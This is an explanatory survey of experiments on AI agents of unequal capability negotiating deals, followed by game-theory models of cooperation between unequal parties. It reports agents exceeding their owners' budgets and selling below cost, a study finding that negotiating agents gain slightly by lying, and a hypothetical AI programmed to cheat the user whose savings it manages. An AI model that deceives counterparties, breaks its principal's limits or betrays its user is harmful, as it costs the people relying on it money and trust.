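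## Experiments in which stronger and weaker AI agents bargain

When two AI agents from the same developer bargain, the more capable one usually gets the better deal. Capability predicts the outcome less reliably when the agents come from different developers, because some models concede more readily than others that are about as good at other tasks. More capable agents also tend to find deals with a larger total surplus, and they rarely accept terms that would lose them money.

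Some experiments set a stronger model against a weaker one. Others use self-play, in which the same model takes both sides. Self-play shows how much surplus a model finds and what mistakes it makes, but not whether a stronger agent would take more from a weaker one, because both sides are equally capable.

### Opus against Haiku in a real market

In Project Deal, the market that produced the two bike sales, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent and $100 each to spend. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had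 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed markets, so the results are good evidence of how much the model matters. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. If the models were equally good at bargaining, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% of the time for buyers.

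Some of Opus's advantage came from its opening price. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Anthropic warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities, because the completed sales were not a random sample of possible sales.

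The extra deals that Opus agents made in the mixed markets may have been deals that would otherwise have gone to Haiku agents, rather than additional trade. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly less than a quarter of the 782 deals across all four markets.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, but a group of 28 is also too small to reveal a modest preference.

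The participants were volunteers trading inexpensive things with colleagues, and both models came from the same developer. Companies with more at stake might give their agents harsher instructions. Still, a difference of a few dollars per sale appeared even though nobody was trying to exploit anyone.

### What weaker agents lose in consumer sales

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so some negotiations should have ended without a sale.

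To estimate what a weak agent costs its owner, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that all seven of these pairings completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Amount paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% more |
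| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

The percentages for sellers' losses measure the fall in the price paid, although the paper describes them as lost profit and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) repeats this. The fall in profit must be larger. If a seller with costs of $80 gets $86 instead of $100, revenue falls by 14% but profit falls by 70%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property sales dominate the last column.

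Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, but the experiment's design may explain this. A strong seller gave even an equally strong buyer only 6% off the retail price. A weak buyer could therefore lose little more than that 6% unless it paid above retail, while a weak seller could give away its whole margin. In Project Deal, where there was no retail price to anchor the talks, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount from having the weaker model.

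Other experiments found different effects of being the buyer or the seller. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of the 13 models tested captured more surplus as sellers than as buyers, but none closed more deals as a seller. Zhu and colleagues saw the same trade-off between price and completed sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin on completed sales but made too few sales. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and number of sales better, and earned 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 from the same products.

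Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger models got better deals both as buyers and as sellers, whether they faced one another or DeepSeek-R1. All six models came from the same family and generation, so differences between developers cannot explain the result.

Weaker agents also tended to break their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. In one example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. But OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, went over budget in 2.7% of cases, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%.

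Many buyer agents told the seller their budget early in the conversation, although their instructions discouraged it. Some sellers then asked for the full budget, even when that was more than the retail price, and the buyers accepted. A large budget also seemed to make buyers less demanding. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

### Whether better agents enlarge the surplus

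A weaker agent might still benefit from a stronger partner if the two find a much better deal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, looked for both effects in more than 5,000 games among over 30 models. The agents divided a set of items in one type of game, negotiated a treaty in another, and decided together which projects to fund in the third. The researchers measured capability by each model's Elo rating on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

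As capability rose, the agents together captured more of the available surplus, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. A weaker agent can therefore lose even when the total surplus captured grows. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models.

The type of game also mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. An April 2026 Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ranks the games differently, reporting the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, while agents in the funding game struggled more with coordination. The thesis judged fairness by Nash's solution in the first two games and, in the funding game, by a rule that sets each party's contribution according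 to how much it benefits. It is therefore not yet clear whether treaties protect weaker agents, or whether the result would hold under a different definition of fairness.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also found that when the parties' interests conflicted sharply, results sometimes got worse as capability rose. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining.

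Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared the surplus from negotiated supply contracts with a theoretical maximum. A seller makes goods for $30 each, a buyer resells them for $60, and the two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or 40, but the seller considers both equally likely. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They called each developer's best model its flagship and its previous-generation model its baseline.

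The self-play results were:

| Models | Share of possible surplus | Rounds to agreement | Share of possible surplus after the cost of delay | Negotiations ending in a loss for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Flagship models found better contracts by exchanging more offers. Liang and Xu conclude that capability determines how much value agents create, but this holds only when delay reduces the value of an agreement very little. When they discounted later agreements according to the parties' patience, the flagship models' advantage over the baseline models disappeared. Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the loss from delay will often be small, but it becomes large if a person has to approve every offer.

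Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from two models that did not reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted such contracts in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reason this way and accepted them in only 2.9%. In about four-fifths of the bad deals that Liang and Xu examined, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The models had explicit instructions to reject loss-making contracts, so they either miscalculated or failed to follow the rule.

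Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the two worst models were also among the oldest. Liang and Xu never paired a baseline model with a flagship, so the 19.2% is the rate at which weak agents blunder against equally weak partners. A strong opponent might correct such errors or exploit them, but the experiment did not test this.

### Who gets the surplus when the models differ

Liang and Xu did pair OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with its mid-tier GPT-5-mini. The buyer's share of the surplus depended on both models:

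| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini would have in the same role against the same opponent. GPT-5-mini was worse off facing GPT-5.2 than facing another GPT-5-mini. The total surplus barely changed, at 96.8% of the maximum in mixed pairs and 96.1% in equal ones, but GPT-5-mini's share fell by about a sixth, from 41.9% to 35.2% as a buyer and from 58.1% to 47.7% as a seller.

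The flagship's greater willingness to wait may explain part of this. As the seller in mixed pairs, GPT-5.2 took an average of 2.46 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini. *TERMS-Bench* found a similar link between longer bargaining and higher surplus. In one seller setting, Doubao 2.0 Pro settled after about two rounds and scored 0.55 on its measure of surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75.

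Models from different developers also have bargaining habits, unrelated to capability, that affect the split. When two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer got 91.4% of the surplus. The buyer's share was 53.9% between two copies of Gemini 3 Pro and 37.9% between two copies of GPT-5.2. A capability gap between buyer and seller cannot explain these differences, because both sides used the same model. Allowing only numerical offers did not eliminate the differences, so they do not come only from how persuasively each model writes.

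Liang and Xu then paired the three flagships with one another. The table shows how much of the surplus each one kept, with Qwen's share as a buyer worked out from the other results:

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Qwen3-Max was a good buyer but a very poor seller that tended to add a small margin to its costs. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82–92% of the surplus in its first offer. Changing the seller model moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as switching the seller between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

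Liang and Xu conclude that a developer's bargaining profile can outweigh capability. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they matched flagship models by their place in each developer's range without checking that the models were equally capable on a common measure. Gemini 3 Pro, which did best in these pairings, also led the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2025. Greater capability could therefore explain some of its success, but it cannot explain why Qwen3-Max did much better as a buyer than as a seller.

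*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found strong differences in style. It tested six models in a simple sale where the object was worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games in each role, facing every model including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general benchmarks, yet the smaller model bargained far worse. Differences in general capability can therefore understate differences in bargaining skill.

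The same study included a game in which one agent proposes how to divide a resource and the other can accept or refuse. If the two cannot agree, both get nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did noticeably better as the proposer than the other models, with an average payoff of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini. The weaker model could have threatened to refuse, but it seems to have made little use of that threat.

Newer models do not always do better. In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) placed models in an economy where they traded resources, ran production and bid for assets. In games where every player used the same model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned the most. Strong models remained competitive in mixed games, but GLM-4.7 did badly despite being recent. The mixed tournament had only 20 games, too few to rank the models with confidence.

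### Patience written into the prompt

In Liang and Xu's contracts, the parties' patience affected the split more than the choice between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did. Each agent knew both sides' discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus if it was the patient side and about 26% if the seller was. Switching the models' roles had less than half that effect.

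This comparison depends on the ranges that Liang and Xu chose. A discount factor of 0.4 means a deal loses 60% of its value each round, which is extreme impatience, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini are neighbouring models in the same product line. Comparing a slight difference in patience with a gap of several model generations could reverse the result.

They also report that patience explained 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that their design could account for. That was only 15% of the total variation, so patience explained about 14% of the total. The analysis used self-play, in which both sides were equally capable, and did not include the developer as a factor, so it cannot show that patience matters more than a capability gap or the choice of developer.

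Patience increased an agent's share of the surplus, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less than predicted. In self-play, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 71% of the surplus, compared with a predicted 91% or so. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40%, compared with a predicted 13%. All nine AI models split the surplus more equally than the theory predicts.

Owners can exploit this by misstating their patience in an agent's prompt. Liang and Xu varied the buyer's stated patience while keeping its true cost of delay at a tenth of the value per round. Five of the nine models earned more for the buyer when the prompt understated its patience, probably because they settled sooner. Sellers did best, on average, when the prompt stated their true patience. These results assume that the other side can see and believe the stated patience. In a real market, the other side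 would have reason to doubt it, so the agent would have to make it credible.

### Information that agents fail to use

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could work out what their opponent wanted but could not reliably use that to get a better deal. The researchers had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, model and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each agreement from 0 (no better for the agent than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal outcome).

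When only the seller had this information, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. Chance could explain the seller's fall but probably not the buyer's rise. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed agents had identified their opponent's main priorities with about 70% accuracy or higher. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. For example, when a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, it didn't get a noticeably higher price.

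Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. The individual offers became more orderly, but the final deals were no more efficient. Among fully informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The researchers repeated their work with DeepSeek-R1.

More recent models have the same weakness. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in sales where one side knew more than the other. The better-informed side got the smaller share. An informed seller got only about 30% of the surplus with the two Claude models, and about 42% with the small Qwen3.5-9B. Greater capability therefore did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Agents would produce this result if they were honest about what they know, or if they were too accommodating.

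Misleading an opponent appears to help slightly. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. An agent that lied more than its opponent tended to get a larger share, by about two percentage points for each standard deviation in the difference between their rates of lying. Other AI models decided what counted as a lie, so this estimate depends on their judgement. The more capable models were not consistently more honest or more deceptive.

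Agents also rely heavily on the first number they see. In the car sales, the final price followed the opening price much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about money. Ríos and colleagues found correlations between opening and final prices of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in self-play. Sellers often opened at a round number such as 50, whatever the object was worth to them. An agent that makes an aggressive opening offer could therefore do well without understanding its opponent, which fits both Gemini's success and the ruby that Opus listed at $60.

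Agents can also fail to use information about their outside options. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People given the same task usually settled at $230,000. Two of the four models settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The researchers then varied how good each side's outside options were and how much time pressure it faced. When the agents had background information about the house, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000, whether the buyer or the seller was in the stronger position.

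Shah and colleagues tested four small OpenAI models, each bargaining only with itself, and found that they ignored their alternatives. This experiment cannot support the study's broader conclusion that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. A price of $225,000, for example, means that the same model did as well as possible as a buyer and as badly as possible as a seller. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if a frontier model bargained with one of these small models.

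### Tools and instructions

An agent's bargaining skill also depends on the software around its model. *PieArena* added one component that tracked what each side seemed to want and another that planned the next round. It first had each model negotiate a job offer with several terms against a copy of itself. Pairs of business students had captured 87% of the possible surplus in the same exercise.

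| Model | Surplus captured without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Grok-3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

Models with low initial scores gained about ten percentage points, while GPT-5 had almost no room to improve. The tools also changed the results when different models faced one another. In negotiations over several issues, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th. Better software can therefore narrow a gap between agents without changing the underlying models.

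In negotiations over several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were correct 80% of the time without the tools and only 57% with them, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of. The tools' benefits elsewhere seem to conflict with the car-sale experiment, where forcing agents to plan their trades did not help. But Cosentino and colleagues imposed a fixed form on each offer, whereas *PieArena* gave agents a running record of the negotiation and a plan for each round.

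*PieArena* also compared GPT-5 with trained business students. GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus when negotiating the price of a property. In a hiring exercise with several terms, the students got 54% on average, but that lead could be due to chance. Some people without a strong agent may therefore be at a disadvantage in simple haggling, though training seems to keep people competitive in more complex deals.

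Instructions had less effect than the choice of model in Anthropic's markets. Project Deal found no clear benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but almost all of the difference was explained by the higher asking prices they had named before the market opened. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

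GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a much larger competition, in which the agents' instructions mattered a great deal. Researchers led by Michelle Vaccaro at MIT invited people from more than 40 countries to design negotiating agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. An agent told to win by ruthless tactics did badly because its opponents often walked away. Another agent, told to build rapport like a therapist and use what it learned to extract as much value as possible, reached deals reliably and claimed a good share of the gains.

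These results are compatible if small differences in tone matter little and extreme ones matter a lot. Anthropic's participants described their preferences in a short interview, and most were trading with colleagues they liked. The competition's entrants were trying to win and wrote elaborate strategies. The overall winner had its agent analyse its goals and set a walkaway point before bargaining, which is more like *PieArena*'s planning tool than an instruction to be friendly or tough.

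### How the findings fit together

In direct comparisons between models from the same developer, the more capable model did better. Opus did better than Haiku, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini, and larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones. The result held across tasks ranging from selling used goods to negotiating supply contracts. Models from one developer probably share many bargaining habits, which makes the effect of capability easier to see.

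When models come from different developers, a large capability gap still seems to decide the outcome, as when GPT-3.5 lost heavily to DeepSeek-R1. When the models are closer in capability, as flagships from different developers usually are, habits such as making bold opening offers or conceding as a seller can matter as much as the gap. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues find a trend across more than 30 models while Liang and Xu find exceptions among three.

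The experiments support some of the five theoretical routes more than others. Mistakes have the clearest link to capability, since weak models accept deals at a loss and exceed their budgets far more often than strong ones. But this route may matter less as reasoning becomes standard in small models. Bargaining power is consistent with the results within model families, where the stronger agent took a larger share even though neither side had a better fallback. As in the theory, though, "bargaining power" describes this advantage and doesn't explain what causes it.

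Patience clearly affects how agents split the gains from a deal, but an agent's owner can set it in the prompt. Capability may still affect the split partly through patience, because stronger agents often hold out longer even when their instructions give both sides the same penalty for delay. The evidence for information as an explanation is the weakest. Agents learn what their opponents want but often fail to profit from it, although weak buyers do get worse deals when they reveal their budgets.

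There is almost no evidence on whether capable agents improve their disagreement points, meaning what they get if talks fail. Liang and Xu set these at zero for both sides, and Shah and colleagues also assigned them. In a real market, a strong agent could look for other offers before bargaining. Opus may have done something like this in Project Deal, where several buyers competed for the ruby it was selling, but Anthropic did not test this separately.

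### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured how the division of gains changes as the gap between two models in the same family grows from one generation to several. Zhu and colleagues partly did this by pairing GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-R1, but those models came from different developers and are now far less capable than the best models. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belonged to the same generation. Zhang and colleagues covered a wide range of ratings but mixed developers, so differences in style could have affected the slope.

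A better test would pair each model in a family with every earlier one, in both roles, and score them all on a common scale such as the ECI. The results could show whether the stronger side's share rises steadily as the capability gap widens, levels off, or jumps once the weaker side starts to make serious mistakes. Without knowing this relationship, nobody can use the capability gaps between deployed agents to estimate what their owners gain or lose.

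The effect of having more agents is also uncertain, because none of the experiments tests what one owner gains from sending out many at once. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having access to agents at all, having better ones and having more of them. Most of the experiments vary only quality. The Princeton thesis includes early results with more than two parties, in which more capable agents kept their advantage and sometimes increased it as agents formed coalitions.

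Most of the results also come from models that developers released in 2025 or early 2026. On 5 December, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) announced a study of five leading models but did not name them or the winner. Even a study of the newest models would not show how agents perform in company purchasing systems, where spending limits, approval rules and automatic profit checks could stop many of the mistakes seen in experiments. Such safeguards would do less to stop a stronger agent from taking a larger share of a deal that both sides still find profitable.

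## When unequal agents can sustain cooperation over repeated dealings

In most of those experiments, the agents negotiated only one deal with each other. Parties that expect to meet again have more to lose by cheating, which can keep both honest without a contract or a court. A capability gap weakens this protection if it lets one side gain more by cheating or lose less when the relationship ends.

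### The value of future dealings

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T, which is more than R, and the victim gets less than P. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating, because R is greater than P. But in a single round each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

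Now suppose that the game repeats. The discount factor δ is again the value today of a payoff one round later, and it now includes the chance that there will be another round. Under a strategy called Grim, a player cooperates until the other side cheats and then cheats forever. Someone facing a Grim player can earn R every round, or T once and P ever after. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

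which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, cooperation requires the relationship to last at least two rounds on average.

If the stronger side could gain 9 by cheating, perhaps because it could take more before the other side noticed, its threshold would rise to 0.75, or four rounds on average. If it could gain only 5 but would still earn 2.5 a round after a breakdown, because it can do much of the work alone, its threshold would be 0.8, or five rounds. The weaker side's threshold is still 0.5, but both sides must be willing to cooperate. At a δ of 0.7, the stronger side would cheat in either case, and the weaker side, expecting this, would not cooperate.

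Giving the stronger side more of the gains can help. In the example where it could gain 9 by cheating, suppose the stronger side gets 3.67 of the 6 they earn each round and the weaker side gets 2.33. If the payoffs from cheating stay the same, both thresholds are now two-thirds, so cooperation can last at a δ of 0.7. At that δ, the stronger side could take up to 3.8 of the 6 before the weaker side would do better by cheating. Even a high enough δ doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two parties that expect each other to cheat will both do so.

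### Unequal resources and productivity

Whether the stronger side is the harder one to keep honest depends on what it is stronger at. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, separated a player's resources from its productivity. In their model, each of n players receives an endowment e every round and contributes a fraction x of it to a common pool. The pool multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity r, which is between 1 and n, and everyone shares the result equally. Player i earns

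u_i = (1/n) Σ r_j e_j x_j + (1 − x_i) e_i

The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player gains by holding back. Full cooperation can last if and only if every player with an endowment satisfies

(δ/n) Σ_{j≠i} r_j e_j ≥ (1 − r_i/n) e_i

The left side is what player i stands to lose when the others stop contributing, and the right side is what it gains now by keeping its endowment. A richer player has more to keep, so its condition is harder to meet. A more productive player's condition is easier to meet because it gets back more of what it contributes. In a pair, a player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 0.95 of each token it contributes, while one with a productivity of 1.3 gets back 0.65. If their endowments are equal, the less productive player is more tempted to cheat.

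Under Grim, one accidental failure to contribute ends cooperation for good. The strategy Win-Stay Lose-Shift recovers from mistakes. A player using it contributes everything if all players gave the same share of their endowments in the last round, and nothing otherwise. After a mistake, everyone withholds for one round and then resumes contributing. This punishment is milder than Grim's, so the strategy needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation.

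Hauser and colleagues tested the model on 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. The table gives the lowest δ that the model requires under each strategy and the results of the experiment. The surplus is the pair's earnings minus its endowments.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ, Grim | Lowest δ, Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Share contributed | Surplus |
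|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 72% | 43% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | Impossible | 49% | 29% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 73% | 44% |
| More productive player richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 74% | 55% |
| More productive player poorer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible | Impossible | 46% | 23% |

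Contributions were high in the three treatments where cooperation could survive mistakes and low in the other two. When only endowments differed, the Grim strategy could have sustained full cooperation in theory, but people contributed less than half of what they had.

The surplus was largest when the more productive player had more to contribute. Compared with equal endowments, that player's earnings rose from 71.6 to 84.2 tokens a round, while the less productive player's fell only from 72.2 to 70.8. Cooperation broke down when the less productive player had more to contribute, because that player would earn 72.5 tokens a round if both contributed everything and 75 if neither contributed anything.

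Extreme inequality prevents cooperation because the poorer player has too little to withhold. If both players have a productivity of 1.6 and one holds more than 80% of the total endowment, cooperation can't be sustained even if the players are perfectly patient. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player holds about 69% of the total. The lowest δ that sustains cooperation under Grim is then 0.17.

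These benefits depend on how contributions turn into gains. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports similar experiments with more than 1,600 people. They confirmed that, in both pairs and groups of four, a richer, more productive player raises the surplus when gains grow in proportion to contributions. But when the group got a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold, unequal endowments always lowered the surplus. Players could reach the threshold in many ways, and unequal players could disagree about which was fair. In the early rounds, many pairs with unequal endowments missed the threshold or overshot it.

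### Unequal memory

A more capable agent might also use more complicated strategies than its opponent can. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much more complicated those strategies must be to exploit a simpler player. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its action, and its current state and the opponent's action together determine its next state. Grim needs two states, one for cooperating and one for cheating.

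Ben-Porath studied zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee by playing as well as possible, which may mean choosing at random. Let V be the value of a single round. Let V(n, Q(n)) be the value per round when the game repeats forever and each player picks an automaton, the first with at most n states and the second with at most Q(n). The theorem is:

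If Q(n) ≥ n and ln Q(n)/n → 0 as n → ∞, then V(n, Q(n)) → V.

The larger player therefore has no lasting advantage unless its number of states grows exponentially with n, the smaller player's number of states. Having n² or even n¹⁰ states is not enough.

The smaller player can defend itself by picking a random sequence of n moves and repeating it. The larger automaton's state at the start of the sequence determines how it will respond to the next n moves. The chance that any one response does much better than V against a random sequence shrinks exponentially with n. An automaton with Q(n) states has at most Q(n) possible responses, so unless Q(n) also grows exponentially, the chance that at least one of them does much better than V goes to zero.

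A large enough automaton can win by first working out which machine it faces and then playing the best reply, but it needs a separate branch for every machine the opponent might have chosen. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) finds that in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, it takes about 2^k states to predict an opponent with k states almost perfectly. That is about a thousand states against 10, and about 10³⁰ against 100, although the formula becomes exact only as k grows large. A somewhat smaller machine, with about 1.999^k states, still wins nearly every round.

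A modest gap in memory therefore gives almost no advantage in pure conflict if the smaller player has many states and randomises well. The theorem is consistent with weaker agents losing in bargaining experiments, because it assumes that each player picks the best strategy its memory allows, and weak agents often choose badly. The theorem also concerns averages over an infinite game, and Neyman and Spencer did not establish how long the larger player takes to start predicting its opponent.

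Ben-Porath extended the result to games where both sides can gain. When the gap between two players' memories is less than exponential, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those of players with unlimited memory, so the player with less memory can still punish cheating. When the gap is exponential, the player with more memory can foresee a punishment that relies on unpredictable moves and avoid part of it, which is like raising P for that player. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the punishment is to cheat and foreseeing it doesn't help.

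Limited memory can support cooperation. If both sides know which round is the last, each will cheat in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Ben-Porath cites a proof by Neyman that cooperation can still arise if the complexity of the players' strategies is limited, even if the limit is very high.

### Unequal depth of reasoning

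Level-k models describe players who follow such reasoning for only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on.

Suppose that level-0 players use Grim throughout a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs and nothing for the victim of cheating. A level-1 player cooperates until round 20 and then cheats. A level-2 player expects this and cheats from round 19, while a level-5 player cheats from round 16. All of them also cheat for the rest of the game once the other side has cheated. Against a level-1 opponent, the level-2 player earns 60 in total and the opponent earns 55. Against the same opponent, the level-5 player earns 54 and the opponent earns 49. Both earn less in the second case because the level-5 player wrongly assumes that its opponent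 reasons almost as deeply as it does.

Cognitive-hierarchy models assume that players expect their opponents to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. A player who thinks that 60% of opponents are at level 0 and 40% at level 1 would expect a payoff of 60.4 from waiting until round 20 to cheat and 60 from cheating in round 19. This player therefore cooperates for one round longer than a level-2 player in a level-k model would. Results in both kinds of model depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about level 0. Deeper reasoning helps only if the player correctly judges how deeply the other side reasons.

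### When only one side can predict the other

An agent that could run a copy of its opponent would not have to guess how the opponent reasons. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied what happens when only one side can do this. They had AI agents in mind, because anyone with an agent's source code may be able to run it in advance.

In the paper's main example, Alice can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it cheats, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. If they deal only once, Bobble would cheat, so Alice refuses and neither gains anything.

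Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do. She cannot always simulate in equilibrium, because Bobble would then never cheat and she could save the fee. She cannot always trust blindly either. In the best equilibrium for both, she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble programs the AI to cheat 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. A lower fee would not make Alice simulate more often, but it would make Bobble cheat less. At $2,000, the AI would cheat only 2% of the time.

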